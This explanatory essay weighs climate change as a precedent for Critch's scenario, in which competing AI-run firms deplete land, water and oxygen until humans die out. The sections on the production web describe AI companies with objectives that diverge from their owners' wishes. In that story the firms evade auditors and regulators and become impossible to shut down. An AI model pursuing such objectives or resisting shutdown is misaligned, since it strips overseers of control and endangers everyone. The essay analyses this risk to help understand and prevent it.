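# Climate change as a precedent for AI-run economies making the Earth uninhabitable

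## The climate case and the AI scenario it is compared with

Present-day climate change is the warming of the Earth that people have caused since the nineteenth century, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas. It is an example of uncoordinated harm, which results from the combined effect of many actors' separate choices, with no common plan and no intent to cause it. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear similar harm from an AI-run economy, in which AI systems make most production and investment decisions and do most of the work. They fear that, even if no single AI system seized power, the economy's many competing firms could together cause habitability loss, a change in air, water, temperature or land that leaves the Earth, or large parts of it, unable to support human life.

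People also compare AI with climate change in looser ways. In a blog post, *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Isabel Dahlgren likens the AI safety movement to the climate movement. She observes that both debates centre on a point of no return, and she suspects that in both cases political will is lacking more than technical solutions are. The argument from precedent is a narrower comparison between a physical process that scientists have measured for decades and an economic process that has not happened.

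### How burning fossil fuel warms the Earth

Coal, oil and gas contain carbon that living things took out of the air millions of years ago. When these fuels burn, the carbon joins with oxygen and enters the atmosphere as carbon dioxide. This gas lets sunlight through to the land and sea, which warm up and give off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. Less energy then leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface warms until it radiates enough to restore the balance. Carbon dioxide and other gases that have this effect, including methane, nitrous oxide and some industrial gases, are called greenhouse gases.

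The Earth is still far from energy balance. The gap between incoming and outgoing energy is now the largest since monitoring began, and the ocean takes up 90% of the excess heat, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, as reported in *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) by the Emirati news agency WAM. The cause is the buildup of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide rose from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to about 426.8 in 2025, according to WMO figures in The New Indian Express' *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026). WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) reports that concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide in 2024 were the highest in 800,000 years.

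Most countries add to global carbon dioxide emissions, but no single country produces the majority. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, or 43.3 billion including deforestation and other changes in land use. China accounts for 32% of the fossil total, the United States for 13%, India for 8%, the European Union for 6%, Japan for 2.5% and the rest of the world for about 38%. Even China could not end the warming by stopping its own emissions. Within each country, the emitters are power companies, steelworks, airlines, farms and households, each burning fuel for its own ordinary purposes.

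Scientists measure the resulting warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C a decade. Of the 1.26°C of average warming observed over 2016–2025, they attribute 1.24°C (range 1.0 to 1.5°C) to people.

Single months and years can run well above that trend. November 2026 was the first month on record to pass 2°C, at 2.05°C in preliminary data, according to The Straits Times' *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C* (2026). A strong El Niño, a recurring event in which the tropical Pacific releases stored heat, helped push the figure up. 2026 as a whole is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. However, the European Union's Copernicus climate service does not count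 one such year as a breach, because the limit refers to an average over a longer period, according to WAM's *Copernicus predicts 2026 to be second-warmest year on record* (2026).

### Critch's production web

The fullest statement of the AI scenario is a set of stories that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world, rather than one dominating it. In each story, humanity dies out as a result of AI technology, and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

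In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let it manage their staff directly, including settling conflicts. Firms that keep human managers begin to fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software, and some companies even replace their chief executives with it.

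Automated companies then start to trade with one another. They negotiate faster than firms that wait for human approval, and they form a small economy in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. Manufacturers with robots join them and can build almost anything if they have the materials, a site and electricity. At some point this network, which Critch calls the production web, can run with no input from outside companies. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of its companies, and those workers leave with generous retirement packages.

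Each company loosely maximises production in its sector, though its exact aim is hard to state. Critch adds that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which early training shaped to yield productive business habits. For a while, the difference between maximising production and these true objectives hardly matters to anyone, because the companies sell people an abundance of goods at very low prices.

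Regulators lose control during this period of plenty. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors no longer have the records that ordinary payments would have left. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts offer no remedy either, because antitrust law, as Critch describes it, aims to protect consumer welfare, and consumers are getting abundant cheap goods.

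By the time people understand that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer need to please people. Resources that are "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" gradually run down until humans can no longer survive. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

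Critch then gives three more versions of the story. In the second, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep pace, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose significance. Governments find that they could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The fourth version takes little more than a year and involves decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and hold money in a digital currency. Three of them eventually cover the planet with factories that build more factories. All four versions end with the same depletion of land, water and oxygen.

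Critch uses the repetition to make a point about causes. He calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, and his everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because a walker who wanders off will hurry to catch up while the rest keep going. It is agent-agnostic because people can swap places at the front and back without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce plays the role of the shared destination. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop that rewards faster ways of producing and eliminates slower ones, including human labour, regardless of which company automates first.

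If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one AI system or company would not avert the outcome, because a competitor would carry out the missing step. Stopping or correcting just one might even be harder than changing the conditions for everyone, much as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to hold back one hungry friend. Critch still wants developers to give each system a strong preference against human extinction, and he also wants society to reduce the competitive pressure.

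Critch does not use climate change to make this case, but his two tests fit the fossil economy fairly well. On robustness, CSIRO reports that annual fossil emissions rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to about 38 billion in 2026, with dips at the two oil crises, the dissolution of the Soviet Union (3.3%), the financial crisis of 2009 (1.5%) and the COVID-19 pandemic (5.7%). After each dip emissions rose again, generally to a new high. The largest emitter also changed over that period, from the United States to China. But none of those shocks was a deliberate attempt to change the fossil economy's course. Deliberate policy may still curb emissions that recover after a recession, and growth in total emissions has slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% in the last.

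### The argument from precedent

With both cases in view, the argument that joins them can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many actors, none of whom intended harm, have changed the atmosphere and warmed the planet.
2. Knowledge of the harm did not stop them.
3. The same structure would recur among AI producers, meaning firms or systems in an AI-run economy that make goods or build industry with little or no human labour.
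4. Whatever has limited the climate harm would be weaker in an AI-run economy.
5. Therefore an AI-run economy could cause habitability loss although nobody planned it and no AI system took over.

The first two premises concern the past, and evidence can settle them. The word "intended" in the first needs some care, because a company can foresee a harm without intending it. A power company that has read the science knows that its chimneys add to the warming, but the warming is a side effect of selling electricity, not the company's purpose. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) has a category for this kind of harm. It sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies using a decision tree, whose first question is whether some unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. Cases where no such group exists fall under "diffusion of responsibility". *TASRA* also notes that an earlier taxonomy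 by Roman Yampolskiy missed some risks because it assumed that the creators of an AI system share a single intention.

The third premise is a forecast, and a critic can question whether the production web would turn against its owners. Shareholders need air and water, so a company whose AI systems faithfully served them would have as much reason to secure those as to secure electricity for its factories. Critch's story avoids this difficulty by supposing that the companies' real objectives came out of training and differ from what anyone wanted. A defender can add that competition would make the difference hard to correct, since a board that slows its company down to check for it will lose business to boards that do not. Both points are plausible, but they make the premise depend on how well developers can align AI systems with the companies' owners, and the history of carbon emissions has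 no bearing on that.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Warming of about 1.4°C has not made the Earth uninhabitable, so an exact parallel would give reason to expect only serious harm from AI-run economies. To conclude that they would make the Earth uninhabitable, the argument needs a constraint that has worked on human emitters and would fail on AI producers. The obvious candidate is the need for food, breathable air and tolerable heat, which the people who run a coal company have and a machine may not.

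A single case can show that something is possible. The climate record shows that people can change a planet's atmosphere without intending to, and can keep doing so after they understand the effect. A single case can also reveal a mechanism if observers can trace each step. In the climate case, they can trace how burning fuel raises the concentration of greenhouse gases, which changes the Earth's energy balance and raises its temperature.

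The climate case cannot show how often such processes end badly. Estimating that would require knowing how many problems had the same structure and how many of those people solved, and climate change comes to mind as a precedent because it is unsolved. At least one similar problem went better. Many separate manufacturers once released gases that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase out the gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and Forster and colleagues report that emissions have fallen substantially since the 1990s, although the decline has stalled over the past decade. Someone who took ozone depletion as the precedent for an AI-run economy would be much more hopeful, but even together the two cases don't give a probability.

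### Damage, collapse and extinction

The argument's conclusion also covers outcomes of very different scale, and discussions of both climate and AI tend not to distinguish between them.

Damage means that people die, fall ill or lose their homes and livelihoods while societies go on functioning. Climate change already causes a great deal of it. The European heatwaves, drought and wildfires of 2026 led to more than 30,000 excess deaths, according to preliminary estimates in the WMO report, as cited by The New Indian Express. A single heatwave in April exposed an estimated 146.5 million people in India to extreme heat. Europe and India still have working governments, harvests and hospitals.

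Collapse means that such systems break down over large regions and do not soon recover. Very many people might die, but some would survive, and their descendants might or might not rebuild. Extinction means that nobody survives, and extinction risk is the probability of that outcome. Existential risk is broader because it also includes permanent collapse and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

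Habitability loss can lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on how far it spreads. If one region becomes too hot or too dry to live in, the result may be damage on a terrible scale, or the collapse of the states there, while people elsewhere carry on. Extinction requires the loss to reach every place where a group of people could survive. Evidence for a smaller outcome is therefore weak evidence for a larger one. For example, thirty thousand deaths from warming in one summer do not show that warming could kill everyone.

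Critch's story ends in extinction, but he describes its final step most briefly. Arable land and drinking water can run out in one country and last in another, so they would have to be depleted almost everywhere to kill the last survivors. A real shortage of oxygen would reach everybody because the atmosphere mixes. But Critch gives no quantities for any of these resources, and he does not say which industrial process would use up the oxygen or how long it would take. The climate case has such figures for each step in its causal chain, and the harm measured so far falls short of extinction.

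## How separate emissions add up to a change in the planet

When a coal plant closes, its emissions stop, but the carbon dioxide it has already released goes on warming the planet. Land and ocean have absorbed about 56% of the carbon dioxide people emitted each year over the past six decades, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Each year's remainder adds to what earlier years left behind, so warming follows the running total of emissions rather than the amount emitted in any one year.

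The COVID-19 pandemic showed how little a brief drop in emissions matters. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 2 billion tonnes, but people had already emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of the gas between 1850 and 2019. Its concentration in the atmosphere kept rising in 2020, and Allan and colleagues report no detectable drop in its growth rate. Unlike carbon dioxide, methane breaks down within about a decade, so steady methane emissions keep their share of the warming roughly constant instead of adding to it every year.

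For carbon dioxide, the relation between total emissions and warming is close to a straight line. Each 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Two effects roughly cancel to keep the line straight: as the gas builds up, each further tonne traps a little less heat than the last, but the land and ocean also absorb a smaller share of it. Anyone can then estimate the warming from a given emitter by multiplication:

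warming = 0.45°C × (tonnes of carbon dioxide ÷ 1,000 billion)

For the 2,390 billion tonnes emitted up to 2019, this gives 1.08°C, close to the 1.07°C of human-caused warming that Allan and colleagues estimate for 2010–2019. The match is partly coincidence, because methane and other gases added further warming while aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, offset some of it.

A firm that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years emits 3 billion tonnes in total, which warms the planet by 0.00135°C. That is too little to detect against ordinary changes in the weather. The world emits 43 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.02°C, as much as 14 such firms would add in 30 years. At that rate, carbon dioxide alone adds half a degree every 25 years.

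Cutting emissions slows this process but does not end it. To hold the temperature steady at any level, people must reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. The benefit of a cut is also slow to appear. Even the difference in temperature trends between a low-emissions future and a high-emissions one may take around 20 years to emerge from natural variability, according to Allan and colleagues. An emitter therefore pays for a cut years before anyone can observe a result, and the effect of one firm's cut alone could never be observed.

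The same arithmetic would apply to an AI-run economy only where its waste lasts or the resources it uses renew slowly. Some groundwater takes thousands of years to refill, and many factories that each drew a modest amount could together drain it. Waste heat would not build up this way, because the planet radiates it into space. The warming it causes depends on how much energy the machines are using at the time and would fade soon after they stopped.

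### The price an emitter would set for itself

Economists measure the harm from emissions with the social cost of carbon, the money value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does, anywhere and at any later date. Estimates vary widely, partly because economists disagree about how much weight to give harm in the distant future. A round figure of $200 a tonne will serve as an example.

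Suppose one more tonne of emissions does $200 of damage worldwide, a figure called the social cost of carbon. A government that cared about the whole world would charge its emitters $200 a tonne, and they would make every cut that costs less than that. But if a country bears a tenth of the damage and its government considers only its own citizens, the government will charge $20. The country then forgoes a cut that costs $50 a tonne and would prevent $200 of damage, because $180 of the benefit would go to foreigners. In general, such a government sets a price of *s* times the social cost of carbon, where *s* is its country's share of the damage.

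If ten such countries can each cut one tonne for $50, they would all gain from an agreement to do so. Each would pay $50 and avoid $200 of damage, $20 for each of the ten tonnes, for a net gain of $150. But a free rider, a country that leaves the cutting to the other nine, would avoid $180 of damage and pay nothing. Whatever the others do, a country that does not cut saves $50 and suffers only $20 more damage, so it is $30 better off. If all ten reason this way, none of them cuts and each forgoes the $150.

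Smaller emitters have even less reason to hold back. If a company's owners bear a millionth of the world's damage, each tonne it emits costs them $0.0002. For the firm that emits 100 million tonnes a year, the owners' annual share is $20,000 of the $20 billion in damage. They may understand the science and dread what warming will do to them, but burning the coal still earns them more than it costs them.

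This calculation leaves out some real motives for cutting emissions. Cuts in greenhouse gases also improve air quality, as Allan and colleagues note, so a country keeps part of the benefit. Voters and shareholders may also care about foreigners or their own grandchildren. These motives push the price above $20, but not necessarily to $200. The price also depends on an emitter's share of the damage, which can be far smaller than its share of the emissions. A desert state with a vast oil company may account for several per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions but much less of the world's losses.

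### Whether one emitter does any harm

Some philosophers go further and deny that a small emitter does any harm, in which case there would be nothing to charge for. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and concludes that no defensible one does. His example is a Sunday pleasure drive in an SUV that burns a lot of petrol. He argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, because the planet would warm even if he stayed at home, and his exhaust alone could not warm it. Nobody can trace a flood or a heatwave to his trip. He also sees no reason to single out this drive as the cause among all the other conditions that had to be in place.

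The argument relies on an everyday test for causes: whether the harm would have happened anyway. That test gives strange answers when the causes together are more than enough to produce the harm. If two poisoners each put a fatal dose in the same cup, the victim would still have died if only one of them had done so, and by this test neither killed him. The answer also depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Climate change would have happened without the firm in the example above, but warming of exactly this size would not.

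In 2011, John Nolt estimated that the average American's emissions are responsible for the suffering or death of one or two future people, a figure he calls crude in his abstract on the philosophy index PhilArchive. Kawall (2011) reconstructs the reasoning in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*. The average American accounts for about one two-billionth of the emissions, and climate change may kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years, so the average American's share of that harm is about one person.

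Kawall objects that a two-billionth of the responsibility for two billion harms is not the same as responsibility for harming one person. For example, someone who took one second of life from each of two billion people would remove about 63 years in total, roughly a lifetime, but would not have killed anybody. Nolt's division gives the size of an average share, but it doesn't show whether a particular American makes anyone worse off.

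John Broome replies in *Against Denialism* that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can grow until the weather everywhere is different. If Sinnott-Armstrong takes his drive, in a few decades typhoons will form at different times and places than if he had stayed in, and different people will die. Nobody can know whether the change will be for better or worse, and Broome thinks the two are about equally likely. He therefore looks at expected harm, the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. More carbon dioxide makes bad outcomes slightly worse or more likely on average, and the social cost of carbon measures that average. Broome concludes that the drive certainly does expected harm, even though it may turn out to do no actual harm.

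Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, replies that this argument leads to absurd conclusions. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so by the same reasoning everyone ought to skip a breath now and then. Bakshi adds that staying at home also disturbs the atmosphere, so if any disturbance counts as expected harm, people do wrong whether they drive or not.

Neither objection seems decisive. The carbon in a person's breath came from food, and plants had recently taken it out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the running total. Bakshi considers this reply and says that Broome cannot use it because only expected harm matters to him, but an act that adds nothing to the total has almost no expected harm of this kind. Staying at home changes the weather, but those changes neither help nor harm anyone on average. The expected harm comes from added warming, and staying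 at home adds no fossil carbon.

Another worry is that such a small expected harm is a poor basis for an obligation. Cullity's *Climate Harms* (2019) questions the strength of the expected-harm argument and favors starting from the harm that emitters do collectively. This fits how people talk about climate change fairly well, since they readily say that "we" are warming the planet. But emitters as a group have never met or decided anything, so they cannot be told to stop in the way that a company can, and someone still has to work out what each of them owes.

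### How large the expected harm might be

In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death. That is about as much as 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes, according to IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person*. The estimate covers deaths between 2020 and 2100 and assumes a particular path for the rest of the world's emissions.

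Bressler's estimate implies that each year of the example firm's operation causes about 22,600 deaths. A year of its emissions raises the global temperature by less than a twenty-thousandth of a degree. Such a small rise can cause that many deaths because it affects billions of people and lasts for decades.

The estimate is also very uncertain. PJ Media's *Another Noble Lie* (2021), a commentary that ridicules the study, quotes the full range from the study's abstract, which runs from 1.71 lives *saved* to 6.78 lives lost for every 10,000 tonnes. For the example firm, the range is from 17,100 fewer deaths a year to 67,800 more. The central estimate is a net loss of lives, but this evidence alone does not rule out that an extra tonne saves lives on balance.

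In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), Broome makes his own tentative estimate that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. The harm from one emitter depends this much on what everyone else does because, although a tonne adds about the same warming whenever someone emits it, that warming probably does more damage in a world that is already very hot.

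These numbers make it hard to excuse a large company on the ground that its share is too small to matter, though they do not settle what an individual driver owes. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* describes research by Quilcaille and colleagues (2025), which found that the emissions of any one of the 14 biggest fossil fuel and cement producers were enough to bring about more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. Each of these producers is therefore a cause of those heatwaves by Sinnott-Armstrong's own test.

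Courts have started to take this kind of evidence seriously. InfluenceMap also describes the case of Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who sued the German energy company RWE because melting glaciers threatened his community. A German court dismissed his claim in May 2025 but accepted that a company could in principle be liable for climate harm.

Unlike a Sunday driver, a fuel producer can argue in its defence that rivals would sell more if it stopped. Critch similarly says that when one AI company fails to take the next step, a competitor takes it. In the oil market, rivals usually replace only part of the lost supply, because losing a supplier raises the price and people then buy less. In a production web, the amount replaced would depend on how many competitors could do the same job, and that number might be small.

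### How separate the emitters really are

The number of emitters depends on where along the supply chain one counts them. Billions of people burn fossil fuel, but relatively few companies extract it. The Carbon Majors database, which the think tank InfluenceMap maintains, attributes emissions to 178 large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Each producer's total includes the carbon dioxide released when customers burn its fuel, calculated from the producer's output, and what the producer itself releases, for example by burning off unwanted gas.

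In 2024, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, down from 38 companies five years earlier. Governments own all or most of each of the top ten companies, which together accounted for 27.6%. The largest, Saudi Aramco, accounted for 1.65 billion tonnes, more than 16 times as much as the example firm. The five largest private companies (ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips) accounted for only 5.5%, although private companies attract much of the public anger.

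The 178 producers account for 70% of all fossil and cement emissions since 1750, or about 1,270 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that amounts to 0.57°C of warming. InfluenceMap cites a study by Sadai and colleagues (2025) that traces nearly half of present-day warming to the 122 largest producers. The two estimates agree reasonably well.

These shares depend on who counts as the emitter. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel they bought. If a driver in Germany burns petrol made from Saudi oil, the database assigns the carbon dioxide to Saudi Aramco, while national statistics assign it to Germany. Both ways of counting are defensible, because every tonne required somebody to extract the fuel and somebody to burn it. The database doesn't show that 32 boards of directors decided how much the world would emit, since their companies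 also had to find buyers.

The two largest entries on the historical list are the former Soviet Union, with 6.5% of the world total, and China's coal industry from 1945 to 2004, with 5.1%. For most of those years, planners in both countries set production targets, and coal mines did not have to compete to survive. The planners pushed production because they wanted heavy industry. The Soviet Union did compete with the West, so competition between states may have taken the place of competition between firms. Even so, these cases weaken the idea that breaking up or restraining a competitive market would remove the pressure to produce.

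Governments also coordinate over fuel directly. The members of OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting states, agree on how much oil to pump. This may help the climate, because they limit supply to raise the price, and people burn less oil when it is expensive. Fuel subsidies have the opposite effect. Many governments deliberately hold down the price of petrol, gas or electricity, which encourages people to use more.

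Governments' plans for extraction are deliberate too. InfluenceMap cites the *Production Gap Report 2025*, which found that governments plan to produce over 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. In November 2025, at the United Nations climate conference in Brazil, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but countries including Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India blocked it. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that opponents of the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

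So "uncoordinated" is true of climate change only in part. The people who drive cars and heat homes make their choices separately. Those who produce the fuel act together on some matters, and governments that own producers have acted together to protect production. There has never been a common plan to warm the planet, however, and "unintended" holds up better, although the largest producers now foresee the warming and accept it. (How early the companies foresaw it is a question for the history of what they knew.)

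Climate change is a poor example of harm from a crowd so scattered that no one could have stopped it, because a few dozen governments and companies could have made a large difference. But they did not have enough reason to act. A government that owns an oil company can order it to pump less, yet in 2024 emissions rose at 38 of the state-owned companies in the database and fell at 29. Each such government keeps the revenue from its oil and bears only a fraction of the damage, like the country that charges itself $20. A few dozen powerful and well-informed competitors, rather than thousands, might therefore be enough to produce the process that Critch fears.

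### Many AI firms, few suppliers

An AI-run economy could be structured like the fossil economy, with many firms all depending on a few companies for their AI systems. Those suppliers would be in roughly the same position as today's oil and coal producers. Most of the damage would occur when customers used the product, and the suppliers could say, with some justification, that they had only met demand.

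A shared supplier would also make the firms' decisions less independent than they looked. If thousands of factories ran on copies of one system that gave too little weight to the groundwater beneath them, they would all overdraw their wells, even if they never communicated. The harm would still be uncoordinated, because nobody had planned it, but it would be caused by one shared flaw and have little to do with competition between the factories.

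Such a flaw might be easier to correct than the burning of oil. An oil company cannot sell petrol that burns without releasing carbon dioxide, but an AI company can change how its system behaves, and if it runs the system on its own computers, it can change every customer's copy at once. The same concentration would help regulators, who could inspect five suppliers far more easily than fifty thousand factories. Much of this advantage would disappear if suppliers let customers download the systems and run them independently, because a customer could then refuse the correction.

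The suppliers may not want to make the correction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer, because testing takes time and money, and a company that takes more care may lose its lead. The companies also have too little reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, since those people cannot punish them by buying elsewhere. As with the country's $20 price, a supplier that bears only a small share of the damage will pay for only a small share of the safety.

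Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, they lose little if they cooperate and others do not, they gain little by cheating, and they all suffer badly if everyone cheats. In the example of the ten countries, each gains $150 if all of them cut emissions, loses only $30 by cutting alone, and gains only $30 by cheating. These terms are fairly favourable to cooperation, provided the countries can see who is cutting. Real climate negotiations involve nearly two hundred governments whose costs differ widely. A handful of AI suppliers could watch one another more closely, so on this point the AI case looks more hopeful.

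The number of suppliers might shrink further. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that research races with no fixed end tend to produce one dominant company, and a company far ahead of its rivals has less need to sacrifice safety for speed. Their analysis assumes that being first brings a real advantage, which they acknowledge may not be true of AI. A dominant supplier would not face the competitive pressure that drives Critch's story. But it would still bear only a small part of any damage to the air or water unless courts or governments made it pay for the rest.

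## What governments did after the scientists' warnings

Governments can tax, limit or ban emissions that harm others, and scientists have warned them for decades about the damage from carbon dioxide. How governments responded is the main evidence for the second premise of the argument from precedent, that knowing about the harm did not stop it.

### The warnings and their accuracy

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He expected the doubling to take thousands of years, and he later wrote that a milder climate would be welcome. Accounts of governments' delay often start with his calculation, but that is too early, because he was not warning anyone.

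In 1965 a panel of scientists advising US President Lyndon Johnson reported that burning fossil fuels could measurably change the climate by the end of the century. The panel discussed only one remedy, reflecting more sunlight back into space (for instance by scattering bright particles over the ocean), and did not suggest burning less fuel.

In 1979, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney made a firmer estimate, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC's central estimate in 2021 was still 3°C. The committee also explained that part of the warming would be delayed for decades because the ocean warms slowly. Governments that waited to see the warming would therefore be too late to prevent much of it.

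In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and governments set up the IPCC to report to them on the science. After the IPCC published its first report in 1990, governments could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten matched. A projection can miss even if its physics is right, because the modellers guessed future emissions wrongly. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, and 14 of the 17 matched. Hansen's 1988 projection ran too warm in the first comparison, largely because he had assumed more methane and more ozone-destroying gases than people went on to emit.

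So bad forecasts do not explain the delay. Uncertainty may explain a little of it, since nobody in 1979 could know that the middle of Charney's range would prove accurate. But even the bottom of the range, 1.5°C for each doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, meant the planet would keep warming as long as people kept adding more.

### How the climate treaties work

Governments signed their first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but it set no binding limits on emissions. Rich countries agreed to try to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000.

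The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from the 1990 level. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. China and India had no limits, and their emissions grew quickly.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to write their own pledges and stopped trying to negotiate each other's targets. Each country must by law submit a new pledge every five years but has no legal duty to fulfil it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone.

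A government that writes its own pledge can limit it to what it would have done anyway. Each of the ten countries in the earlier example would still make only the cuts that cost it less than $20 a tonne. The Paris Agreement relies on countries watching one another and being embarrassed to fall behind.

The agreement may have had some effect. The head of UN Climate Change, Simon Stiell, credits it with helping to lower projected warming by 2100 from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. It is hard to check how much the agreement contributed, because clean energy became much cheaper in the same years. The lower figure also assumes that countries keep their promises. On current policies, the UN expects about 2.8°C, as IBTimes UK's *COP31 Climate Deal Fails as Fossil Fuel Rift and Finance Row Leave* reports.

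Countries can also leave climate treaties. The Paris Agreement lets a country withdraw by written notice once the treaty has been in force for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the exit clause quoted in the depositary notice in United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The United States, which had left once before and rejoined in 2021, gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left on 27 January 2026. The 1992 convention has an almost identical clause, and a second notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), states that the United States will leave that treaty on 27 February 2027. The presidential memorandum ordering this exit also covered the IPCC, according to World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026).

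The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program describes the United States as the second-largest emitter today and the largest in history. If it leaves the treaty, it faces a year's wait and any disapproval from other governments.

### Why one country can stop a decision

Countries that stay in the treaties make decisions by consensus, although they never formally chose to. The draft rules for the first climate conference allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, as is common in UN bodies. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* recounts that members of OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, opposed allowing such a vote. UNFCCC records show that the conference could not agree on its rules when it met in 1995, so it applied the draft without its voting rule. Governments have worked that way ever since. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who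 led the negotiations in 2026, complained that changing the consensus requirement would itself require consensus.

In practice, the chair of the climate talks has some discretion to pass a decision over objections, though news reports often say that any one of nearly 200 countries can block it. The French president of the session that adopted the convention in 1992 brought down the gavel over Saudi and Kuwaiti objections, and in 2012 the Qatari hosts ignored Russia's request to speak, according to The Financial Express' *No consensus on what consensus is*. A chair can overrule only one or two countries this way, and only if the others tolerate it.

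### The collapse of COP31

The countries in the convention meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. Turkey held the presidency of COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, and Australia ran the negotiations. They wanted the conference to end with a "cover decision", a general political statement, which they named the Antalya Pact. The talks were due to close on Friday 20 November. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they ran until Sunday 22 November, longer than at any previous COP, and ended without the pact.

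The final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and acknowledged that the world would soon pass it, according to Down To Earth. It called for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. It also promoted using carbon capture to trap billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide at power stations and factories before it reaches the air. The draft recalled the agreement governments made at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but did not use the words "fossil fuels".

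Several governments had helped remove the substance from the text. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia insisted on carbon capture, according to Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). India and others resisted the electricity target. Saudi Arabia, Kenya and others opposed guaranteeing that three major scientific reports would arrive before governments review their progress in 2028. Before the talks began, the European Union had ruled out new money for poorer countries.

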